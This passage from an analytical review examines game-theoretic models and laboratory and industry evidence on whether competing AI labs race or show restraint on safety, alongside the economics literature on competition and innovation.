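The critical number of labs here is four. With five labs, each expects to lose $4.3 billion if it races, but it would lose $17.4 billion if it dropped out and the other four kept racing.

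Labs spend more on speed when they have more rivals, because extra spending raises a small chance of winning proportionally more than a large one. A lab that doubles its spending on speed against one equal rival raises its chance of winning from a half to two thirds, an increase of a third. Against four equal rivals, doubling its spending raises its chance from a fifth to a third, an increase of two thirds.

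Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of labs but not the gap between them, so we can't infer from their result about fragmentation whether level labs are less safe than a leader and a follower. To add a gap to the example, we can return to two labs and make the leader's spending on speed more effective than the follower's.

| | Leader's fraction spent on speed | Follower's fraction spent on speed | Chance of disaster |
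|---|---|---|---|
| Labs level | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Leader's spending three times as effective | 19% | 29% | 23% |
| Leader's spending ten times as effective | 13% | 32% | 16% |

A tied lab spends less on safety than a leader does and more than a follower. The leader will probably win, so extra speed adds little to its chances, and most of the danger comes from its own AGI. Extra speed helps the follower more, and most of the danger it faces comes from the leader's AGI. Overall, a close race is somewhat more dangerous than an unequal one.

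Followers in the growth model get discouraged and spend less on research, which saves them money. The follower here hurries instead because its budget is fixed, so it gives up only safety by going faster. Which description fits a lagging AI lab better depends on whether its investors would let it spend less.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, extra resources may improve safety, because developers can then put resources into both safety and capability.

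Even the result about the number of competitors isn't settled. In a model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless, probably because each player then has a smaller chance of the prize and so less reason to risk its survival. Polborn also finds that all players choose the same level of activity even when some value the prize more than others, and that only the most reckless player determines whether a level can last.

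### When tied labs pause together

A lab that divides its budget only once cannot respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two labs that see what the other has done and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The model includes a safety threshold that represents the state of safety research and public institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the labs spend, and labs at full speed advance faster than it does. A disaster can strike only while the best AI model is above the threshold, but it can then come at any time and would end both labs' profits.

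A lab's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Write g for the speed of the threshold as a fraction of full speed, r for the discount rate and λ for the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold. In the simplest case λ is the same however far above the threshold the labs are. For two labs that start level on the threshold, the value of each course, in years of current profit, is:

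racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. In an invented example, α is 0.6, β is 0.4, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3. If both labs slow from full speed to the threshold's speed, each loses 30 percentage points of yearly profit growth from its own capability but regains 20 because its rival also advances more slowly. A lab therefore loses 10 points if both slow and 30 if it slows alone. These two losses are the boundaries between the model's three regions.

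| Yearly rate of disaster above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing, and no permanent pacing |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% | 2.0 | 5.0 | Pacing, and no permanent race at all costs |

When the danger is 20%, both labs would be 50% better off pacing, but racing can still persist. A lab that expects its rival to race regardless would give up 30 points of growth to avoid 20 points of danger, and it would avoid that danger only until the rival overtook it. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%, and racing would no longer persist at a danger of 20%.

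In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races. Danger depends only on the best model, so a follower that slowed down would lose profit without making anyone safer. Racing also helps it catch up sooner, and once the labs are tied, both can start pacing.

The leader can make everyone safer by slowing down, but whether it does depends on its lead and the level of danger. With the same invented numbers and a danger of 20%, a leader on the threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up if its lead is less than about 1.4 years of full-speed work. If its lead is larger, the follower would cut into the leader's profits for too long before catching up, so the leader keeps racing and accepts the danger. Once the danger exceeds 30%, a leader on the threshold slows down regardless of its lead.

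When tied labs are already above the threshold, they pause if it will rise to their level soon enough, which means within about 1.6 years at a danger of 20%. If it would take longer, they race, because pausing would mean giving up growth while the danger from their existing models continued.

This reverses the ranking in the growth model, where tied labs do the most research and followers do less. One reason is that research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* costs nothing and an improvement raises a lab's profit by the same percentage whatever its position in the race, so followers aren't discouraged. The other is that a tie on the threshold lets labs keep both their profits and their safety, whereas tied labs in the growth model earn little and have no reason to prolong the tie.

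The ranking concerns speed, though, and a faster lab doesn't always create more danger. A follower adds no danger while it is behind, even at full speed. If both labs race, the gap between them doesn't affect the danger, because the best model advances at full speed either way.

Fudenberg and Koh also solve their model without the restriction to Markov strategies. Both labs can then agree to pace until one of them cheats, and to race forever after that. As long as the danger never exceeds the upper boundary, permanent pacing is possible only if it is worth more than racing, the same condition as with Markov strategies.

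Secrecy matters more, because AI labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival learns of an advance late. In a version with a fixed lag, a lab that breaks the pace builds up a lead before its rival can respond. Under the paper's formulas and the numbers above, tied labs can keep pacing if the lag is at most about 2.9 years at a danger of 20%, or six months at a danger of 12%. Labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models and publish its findings.

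### When stopping is permanent

Pausing is easier if a lab can start again. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a lab that stops development can't restart, and the danger ends only when both labs have stopped. The rate of disaster rises or stays constant as the technology advances.

If each lab sees at once when the other stops, the technology advances only to the point where another step would add no more to a tied lab's profits, in percentage terms, than it adds in danger. In one of the paper's examples, two labs divide a growing prize, and the danger starts at 20% and rises quickly. This ceiling is 1.0 unit of technology if capability doesn't affect the labs' shares of the prize, and 3.5 units if a lead of one unit wins 73% of it.

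The labs either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before reaching it, so a close finish is more dangerous. A lab whose rival has stopped well behind it already has most of the prize, so it has less to gain from a further step than a lab with an equal rival.

If a lab takes time to detect that its rival has stopped, both labs are reluctant to stop first. The one that does loses ground, and remains exposed to disaster, until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both labs race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fast and a further condition on profits holds, both labs eventually stop, but they overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the lag. Suspicion that the rival will never stop has a similar effect, and if it is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

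### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much rivalry shortens the "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets every lab's research share to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

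Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so the labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 8.3 points, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 139 points. Of these 8.3 points, about 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the commercial prize. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

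The share of the danger due to the contest depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If he first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards brings only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it accounts for 44%.

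Gan's inputs are assumptions, and he takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever makes them choose that share. The 7.5 points are therefore what remains after subtracting impatience and the uncounted danger. That is how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

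The method fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes half the computing power an equilibrium choice. If Gan keeps the original strength instead, the labs race even harder. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the uncounted danger would then push labs beyond the assumed share without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger fall in that range, at 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

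Gan fixes the safety share at 5% of computing power in the main results. When Gan raises it to 25% for every lab, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

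### One lab's restraint

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the rivals had not reacted, the chance would have fallen to about 61%, so most of the reduction comes from the first lab's own slowdown.

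UChicago Harris is more hopeful about the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. Gan shows that the reaction depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down, and if it is small, they speed up. The main calibration happens to fall exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a little restraint has no effect on rivals.

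The labs in Gan's model start level and have the same technology. He varies the number of labs but not the gap between them. Under the main calibration, however, his prize formula implies that a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals, or one year behind them, gains 16% less from each month it saves than a lab in a three-way tie. If nothing else changed, that would reduce its research share from 50% to between 25% and 30%.

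In Gan's model, labs therefore race harder when they are close, but this result also depends on the invented size of the prize. If the prize were larger, a lab that is somewhat behind would have the strongest incentive to race.

### What decides between racing and restraint

Whether close labs race depends largely on what they win by being fast. If the first to arrive takes a prize that the labs cannot share, a tied lab usually has more to gain from speed than a clear leader, so close labs race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, because each wants a decisive advantage over the others. It concludes that even a disaster that would destroy everyone need not restrain them. If profits instead grow steadily with capability, a tie offers no special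 reward for speed, and fear of the disaster can hold both labs back.

Restraint also requires each lab to see what its rival does and be able to respond. It is easier for close labs in one respect, because a leader with a small lead gives up little by waiting for its rival, while one with a large lead may prefer to keep it and take the risk. But secrecy is a bigger problem for close labs, since a few months of hidden work can turn a tie into a lead.

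Models of AI races differ on whether a follower adds to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the best AI model is dangerous, so a follower can race without harming anyone. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger, so a hasty follower makes the disaster more likely. Gan's assumption seems better for close rivals, because two labs with almost equally capable AI models could each cause the disaster. The assumption that only the best AI model is dangerous is more plausible when the follower is far behind.

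When the danger is very small or very large, its size determines whether labs race. In between, two evenly matched labs may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Outsiders could change those expectations by making progress easier to verify, or change the payoffs directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. It also finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one lab may try to break away, less stable.

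## Laboratory experiments on investment and corner-cutting

The race models assume that firms calculate perfectly, but real people may not. This assumption is hard to test with data on real firms, because a firm usually gets ahead or falls behind through its own past effort. In a laboratory, a researcher can randomly assign who starts level and who starts behind.

### Random ties and random gaps

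Aghion and colleagues (2014) had 86 people, mostly students in Zurich, play a version of the one-step growth model for money. Two players formed an industry, and in each round one of them could pay for research that might move them up a step. A 20% chance of success cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96, even if the research failed. At the end of the round, the leader received 200 points and the follower nothing. Tied players received 100 points each in the games without competition (Δ = 1/2) and nothing in the games with full competition (Δ = 1). To represent copying, the researchers added 30 percentage points to a follower's chance of success for free.

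Before the first round, every player chose how much to invest if they started tied and how much if they started behind. The computer then picked the starting position at random. Aghion and colleagues drew their conclusions only from these first choices, because later positions depended partly on what the player had already done. For some players, the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and for others it had an 80% chance.

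Full competition raised tied players' investment by 35% in the long games and 28% in the short ones. It cut followers' investment by 20% in the long games and 42% in the short ones. All four changes were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for each), so both the escape-competition effect and the discouragement of followers appeared when people played for money.

The evidence on patience is weaker. Followers' investment fell more in the short games, as the theory predicts, but one statistical test supports this clearly (p = 0.02) and another only marginally. Tied players' investment rose more in the long games, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

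Aghion and colleagues tested the direction of each effect but not its size. We can check the size by solving the game for two players who care only about their expected earnings. The table compares the chance of success that these players would buy with the approximate average that the real players bought. The predicted figures are not in the paper.

| Position and length of game | Predicted, no competition | Predicted, full competition | Observed, no competition | Observed, full competition |
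|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, long | 17% | 35% | 28% | 38% |
| Tied, short | 10% | 19% | 21% | 27% |
| Behind, long | 17% | 5% | 30% | 24% |
| Behind, short | 10% | 0% | 26% | 15% |

Players' investment always changed in the predicted direction, but on average they always invested too much. They also responded less to competition than predicted, except for followers in short games, who cut their investment by about the predicted amount. With full competition, followers in short games should have invested almost nothing, since catching up paid nothing and the game would probably end before they could take the lead. They still bought a 15% chance of catching up. Some of this may be error, because a player whose best choice is zero can only err by investing too much. Some players may also dislike being behind.

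The table also compares close and distant rivals at the same intensity of competition. Under full competition, tied players invested much more than followers. Without competition, followers invested slightly more than tied players, although the calculation predicts equal investment. Being tied seems to have made players invest more only when a tie paid poorly.

In this experiment, more competition reduces what tied players earn while the leader still earns 200, so the gain from breaking a tie doubles from 100 to 200 by design. The results show how people respond to that change, but not whether tougher competition in a real market changes profits in the same way. The players also started with 5,000 points to cover losses, so nobody had to persuade an investor to fund research during an unprofitable tie.

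### Fifty rounds without an inverted U

To study total innovation, Aghion and colleagues had another 118 people play in pairs for 50 rounds at each of three levels of competition. Every pair started tied, the players took turns investing, and a leader could now get more than one step ahead.

Each 0.25 increase in Δ, the level of competition, reduced the share of time that pairs were tied by about five percentage points, which supports the composition effect. But there was no inverted U. The leading player's average final step rose from 11.7 without competition to 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition, and average investment rose by roughly 10% with each increase.

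This result is compatible with the growth model, in which total innovation keeps rising with competition as long as firms are tied more than a third of the time. According to the paper's regression, pairs were tied about 49% of the time without competition and 38% with full competition, so ties stayed above the level at which total innovation should start to fall. Followers probably helped keep ties common by investing more than they should have. A hump as shallow as the one in the earlier worked example, where total innovation changed by about 2%, would also be very hard to detect with 59 pairs.

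The early rounds of the long games are harder to explain, because followers one step behind invested more under full competition than under no competition. They invested less only in the late rounds. Aghion and colleagues think that early followers were looking forward to escaping the next tie. The one-step model rules this out, however patient the follower is. But in the experiment the gap could grow, so followers also had a reason to stop the leader from getting further ahead. The people who fell behind under full competition may also have differed from those who fell behind without it, since these positions were not assigned at random.

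### When competition changes every firm's profit

The curve relating competition to investment changes when competition is defined differently. In *Is there a U-shaped relation between competition and investment?* (Sacco and Schmutzler, 2009), each of two firms decided once how much to spend on cutting its production costs. Research always succeeded, and firms did not advance step by step. Competition was tougher when the firms' products were closer substitutes, which lowered the profit margins of both firms, including the one with lower costs.

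In their model, equal firms invest least when competition is moderate, so the relationship between competition and investment is U-shaped rather than an inverted U. A cost reduction is valuable to a firm that earns a good margin on each sale, and also to one that can use it to take many customers from its rival. As products become more alike, margins shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, while taking customers gets easier. Investment therefore falls and then rises.

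Sacco and Schmutzler tested this in Zurich with 348 students. The table shows investment, on a scale from 0 to 14, in the first ten rounds at each level of competition. In the unequal pairs, the leader started with lower production costs.

| | Poor substitutes | Moderate substitutes | Identical products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firms, predicted | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Equal firms, observed | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
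| Leader, predicted | 9.2 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Leader, observed | 9.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Follower, predicted | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Follower, observed | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

Average investment followed the predicted U shape, but for equal firms only the fall is statistically reliable. The rise of just 0.3 between moderate and intense competition could be chance. For leaders, the rise was clear in these rounds but not in the next ten. Followers invested less as competition got tougher, though the drop was smaller than predicted. Followers in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues also cut their investment. Sacco and Schmutzler suggest that some followers may have overspent deliberately to hurt a leader who had been given an unearned advantage.

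Even the weak rise disappeared once participants also chose how much to sell. Equal firms then invested 6.9 on average under moderate competition and 6.6 under intense competition. With identical products, participants held back output, which supported prices. A firm that sells less also gains less from lowering its cost per unit. Participants may also have feared that a rival would respond to a large investment by sharply raising output. In the game of Aghion and colleagues, players could not soften competition this way because the payoff rule fixed the value of a tie. Real firms often can, so the escape-competition effect may be weaker outside the laboratory.

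Darai, Sacco and Schmutzler (2010), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that increasing the number of firms from two to four reduced investment. But switching from quantity competition to price competition, which is tougher, increased it. This held even with four firms, where theory predicted a decrease.

### Races to a finish line

None of these experiments has a final prize. Other experiments do, and they are more informative about closeness than about intensity, because the researchers varied or tracked the gap between players instead of the profit from a tie.

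In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multistage race and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the model predicted. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, but players in general also invested more as they progressed, which Zizzo could not explain.

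*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports results much closer to the theory. In the experiment, 94 people ran 470 races in which the first to collect 16 knowledge points won a prize. In each round a player could buy zero, one or two points, and if both players bought any, each received an extra point from the other's research. Some races started 16 points from the finish and others about halfway there.

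| Position at the start of the round | Predicted purchase | Observed, longer races | Observed, shorter races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if at least two points ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if at least two points behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Effort was highest in a tie, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Followers should have given up, but they kept buying almost a point a round, even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

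Luck probably explains much of the difference from Zizzo's results. In Kassab and Xie's race, every purchase brings certain progress, so a leader who is two points ahead can always stay ahead, and a follower who understands this should stop buying. In Zizzo's race, progress is uncertain. A small gap matters less to both players because the follower might get lucky and the leader can never relax completely. AI research seems closer to Zizzo's case, since labs don't know in advance whether a new training method will work.

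Players in Kassab and Xie's experiment also invested more after a round in which they had received the extra point. Kassab and Xie interpret this as an incentive effect of learning from a rival. But players received the point exactly when both had invested, so the same pattern would appear if people kept investing when their rival did.

Players also wasted more money in close races. In a longer race for a 20-unit prize, a pair is predicted to spend 9.6 units on research if it starts level, but only 2.8 if it starts two points apart. Actual pairs also lost significantly more of the possible gains when they started level.

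In the endless races studied by Breitmoser and colleagues, subjects reacted far less to small changes in the set-up than theory predicts. In most versions, one player gradually became an entrenched leader. A model in which players make random errors, but less often make errors that would lose them more, described the subjects' behaviour better than one in which players calculate perfectly. It is therefore risky to predict that labs will switch from racing to resting when a model's parameters cross an exact threshold.

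### An AI race with safe and unsafe moves

In all these experiments, players can only choose how hard to work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adds a choice about how carefully to work. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

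An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the player's share of unsafe moves. For a player who made only unsafe moves, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but among the 338 participants they analysed, 56% of moves from the second round on were unsafe in both groups. They also expected a person's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

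Participants with a maximum risk of 10% played unsafe 64% of the time, so a large enough difference in risk may matter. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60%-risk group. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

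The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This looks like copying and resembles the tit-for-tat play common in other repeated games.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though. If one participant plays unsafe throughout and the rival copies, the first participant's later moves will look like responses to the rival, even though the rival is the one copying. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. In that analysis, when a participant's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds that the participant plays unsafe next by only about a third (p = 0.057), compared with 90% in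 their main analysis. The preregistered analysis may understate copying, since copying is one reason a whole pair becomes unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in one specification (p = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and not significant in another that left out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players had been safe. The same equations imply that being ahead goes with more unsafe play after a participant's own unsafe move. In simpler analyses that don't let the effect of being ahead depend on the players' previous moves, leaders were slightly less safe overall, but not significantly.

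Participants in this game start level and can get ahead only by making unsafe moves, so someone who is one step ahead must have made two more unsafe moves than their rival. We therefore can't tell whether the lead changed that person's behaviour or whether less careful people got ahead. Assigning starting positions at random, as the Zurich experiment did, would separate the two explanations.

### Why a follower might invest less and cut more corners

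Followers in the Zurich experiment cut their investment when competition got tougher, while followers in the AI race game may have cut more corners. These results are consistent because going faster had different payoffs in the two games. A follower in Zurich paid 54 points for a 30% chance of progress, and under full competition drawing level brought no immediate income. In the AI race game, a follower who went faster received more money at once and paid nothing unless they caught up.

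With a maximum risk of 90%, a participant could gain by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a participant who does the same ties and keeps 6.8 units on average, after accounting for the likely setback. One who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, never faces the setback, and keeps 16.6 units. A follower may therefore play unsafe to earn extra money without risking the setback, rather than to catch up. An AI lab that trails its rivals has no such exemption, because an accident with its model could still ruin it.

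A discouraged lab might both cut its research and skip a safety test, but none of these experiments lets one player make both choices. To test this, a researcher could assign ties and gaps at random, then let each player decide separately how much research to buy and whether to pay for a test. Varying the profit from a tie would show whether tougher competition changes the two decisions in opposite directions.

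Even that experiment would leave out much of what affects safety spending at a lab. The volunteers decided alone, within minutes, for a few pounds or about 45 Swiss francs. At a lab, safety staff can object to a decision and a regulator may investigate afterwards, so organisations might be more careful than the volunteers. They might also be less careful, because investors can push for an earlier release and the person who skips a test seldom suffers the consequences of an accident.

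In the AI race, an unsafe move also put only the participant who made it at risk. It could not destroy the rival's earnings or hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back when a disaster would hit everyone. Participants saw their exact risk of a setback on screen in every round, whereas labs have to estimate the danger themselves, and a lab that wants to release first has a reason to believe the lower estimates.

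## Industry data on competition and innovation

In the Zurich experiment, the payoff rule made a tie less profitable under competition. Real markets have no such rule, so we need data on firms to tell whether tougher competition leads them to innovate more. The best-known data are the British figures in the 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues, which made the inverted U famous. Other economists have since studied which firms innovate more and which innovate less when new competitors arrive, and their findings are more relevant to AI labs.

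### The British curve

The British data cover 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, after deducting a charge for capital. A value of 0.9 means an average margin of 10%, and a value of 1 means that firms earn nothing beyond their costs. Each industry contributes one data point a year, for a total of 354 because some years are missing.

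The regression gives every industry and every year its own level of patenting, so the curve reflects how patenting changes within an industry as its margins change. If c is the measure of competition, expected patents are proportional to

exp(387.46c − 204.55c²)

This expression is largest when c = 387.46/(2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which corresponds to a profit margin of 5.3%. The median data point is at 0.95, almost exactly at the peak.

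| Average profit margin | Competition (c) | Patents as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.87 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 64% |
| 5.3% | 0.947 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 80% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 56% |

Akcigit and Melitz (2021), in their survey *International Trade and Innovation*, describe the relationship between competition and innovation as positive for most sectors and negative only for the most competitive ones. That is too favourable to competition, because the peak is so close to the median that about half of the data points are on the falling side of the curve.

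The hump in the table is also much steeper than the growth model allows. When firms do not discount the future, total innovation in the model rises by at most about 10% before its peak and falls by at most about 6% after it, whatever the copying rate and the profit from leading. British patents fall by 44% between the peak and a margin of zero. The curve has the shape the theory predicts, but the model's mechanism seems too weak to produce a hump this large by itself.

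Innovation can also affect competition. A firm with a successful invention may gain market power and earn a higher margin, which would make its industry look less competitive. Aghion and colleagues therefore tried to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. They used policy changes that had little to do with research, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations (steel in 1987, for example), the European Single Market programme of 1988 and interventions by the British competition authority (such as its action against brewers in 1986). They also used data on the same industries in France and the United States. The curve was almost unchanged, with a peak at 0.940.

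The inverted U also appeared when Aghion and colleagues averaged the data over five years. When they used research spending instead of patents, the shape was similar but not statistically significant. That sample was much smaller because British firms did not have to report research spending before 1990. Still, the British evidence is weak on research effort, which is what the growth model is about.

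### Do the gaps behave as the model predicts?

The model also predicts that the gap between rivals widens as competition gets tougher. Aghion and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the average firm's productivity falls short of the most productive firm's in the same industry. The gap was larger where competition was tougher. Controlling for industry and year, they estimate that a fall in the average margin from 10% to 5% goes with a gap about five percentage points wider.

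This result supports the model because a simpler theory predicts the opposite. If tough competition drives the least productive firms out of business, the survivors should be more alike. But Aghion and colleagues did not use the policy reforms in this test, so they did not show that competition caused the gaps to widen.

Another prediction is that the inverted U is steeper in industries where firms are close together. A separate curve for the half of the data with the smaller gaps is steeper, and shows more patents at every level of competition. To test the prediction formally, Aghion and colleagues added two interaction terms that let the curve vary with the gap. The terms are jointly significant (p = 0.02), but neither is significant by itself.

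The small size of the two terms is a bigger problem. Going from no gap to the largest possible gap changes the curvature by less than 2%, and makes the curve very slightly sharper where firms are further apart. The case for a steeper curve in close industries therefore depends on the separate curve for half of the data, which is weak support for the prediction most relevant to close races.

### One curve for every industry

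The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), after two of the original paper's authors won the Nobel prize. He objected to its use of a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, because patents weighted by citations are not counts. If patents vary more than such a model assumes, the estimates will look more precise than they are. He also objected to the quadratic curve, because it has to turn down somewhere and so cannot represent innovation that rises and then levels off, and because it fitted the data poorly on the falling side, the part that makes it an inverted U.

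Gelman instead fitted two nearly straight lines joined by a smooth bend, a curve that can rise and then flatten as easily as it can rise and then fall. He still found an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that innovation first increases with competition and then decreases. But he found it only because his model, like the original, gives every industry a curve of the same shape. Industries can differ in how much they patent, but not in where the curve bends or how steeply it falls.

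The growth model gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because whether the curve has a peak, and where, depends on how easily firms copy. If the theory is right, it is a mistake to estimate a single curve for 17 industries. Aghion and colleagues also looked separately at the four industries that innovated most and found part or all of an inverted U in each. This is a lenient test, because a line that only rises or only falls can count as part of an inverted U.

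According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Correa argued in 2012 that the British result comes from a misspecified model. Correa found a break in the British data in 1982, when the United States set up a specialised appeals court for patent cases. Tougher competition went with more innovation before 1982 and had no relationship with it afterwards. The British study counts American patents, so a change in American patent law could well have affected its results. If Correa is right, the falling side of the curve may be an artefact of pooling two periods that should be separate.

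### The United States and France

Results from American data conflict. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation instead of an inverted U. He studied publicly traded manufacturers and used exchange rates to isolate outside changes in competition, since a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper and puts pressure on domestic firms.

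Hashmi attributed the difference between the American and British results to how evenly matched firms are in each country. His modified version of the growth model can produce either an inverted U or a steady decline, depending on how close the firms are. For this to explain both results, British industries must be more evenly matched than American ones, and he found support for this in the data. He also allowed that the results might differ simply because the samples do. A model that fits either result is hard to refute, but if his explanation is correct, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are, and an average curve is a poor guide to any particular industry.

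Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, report that the British findings do hold in the United States, with several measures of innovation. They also found that, within industries, innovation first rises and then falls as a firm's sales grow relative to its rivals'. The two American results may conflict partly because Cavenaile, Celik and Tian measured competition across industries by market concentration, whereas Hashmi used profit margins.

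In France, the relationship between competition and innovation depends on firm size. Askenazy, Cahn and Irac (2008), in *Competition, R&D and the cost of innovation*, used central bank data on 15,593 firms that did some research between 1991 and 2004. In the full sample, firms with lower margins innovated more, by about a tenth for every ten percentage points, and there was no inverted U. Among the largest 2% of firms (359 firms), the inverted U was clear.

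Askenazy and colleagues think the cost of innovation explains the difference. If an innovation is very expensive relative to a firm's size, a moderate change in competition won't affect whether the firm pursues it. In their data, the hump flattened as innovation became more expensive per employee, and where it was most expensive, competition had no visible effect. AI labs are large, but training a leading model is expensive even for them. If the French result applied to AI, changes in competition might have little effect on labs' research.

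The French study has its own weaknesses. Askenazy and colleagues estimated each firm's patents by dividing its research spending by the average research cost of a patent in its sector, rather than counting them. They also measured competition by the firm's own margin instead of the industry's, and a high margin may mean that a firm is ahead of its rivals, not that its industry is uncompetitive.

The French peak came at a margin of 31%, compared with 5.3% in Britain. French margins averaged 32% on the measure Askenazy and colleagues used, so the scales differ and the peaks are not comparable. Neither number can be used to work out whether the AI industry is to the left or the right of its peak.

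Griffith and Van Reenen list studies that support the inverted U in South Africa, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and others that question it in Sweden and Japan. They think the relationship "has held up reasonably well", although the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the British study, so this view is not neutral. We would also expect a positive average effect if innovation rose with competition and then levelled off without falling.

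### Foreign entry into British industries

An industry-wide curve combines firms that innovate more as competition increases with those that innovate less. To separate them, a researcher needs to know which firms are near the frontier before competition increases. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, separated them for British manufacturing between 1987 and 1993, when foreign companies were opening new plants in Britain.

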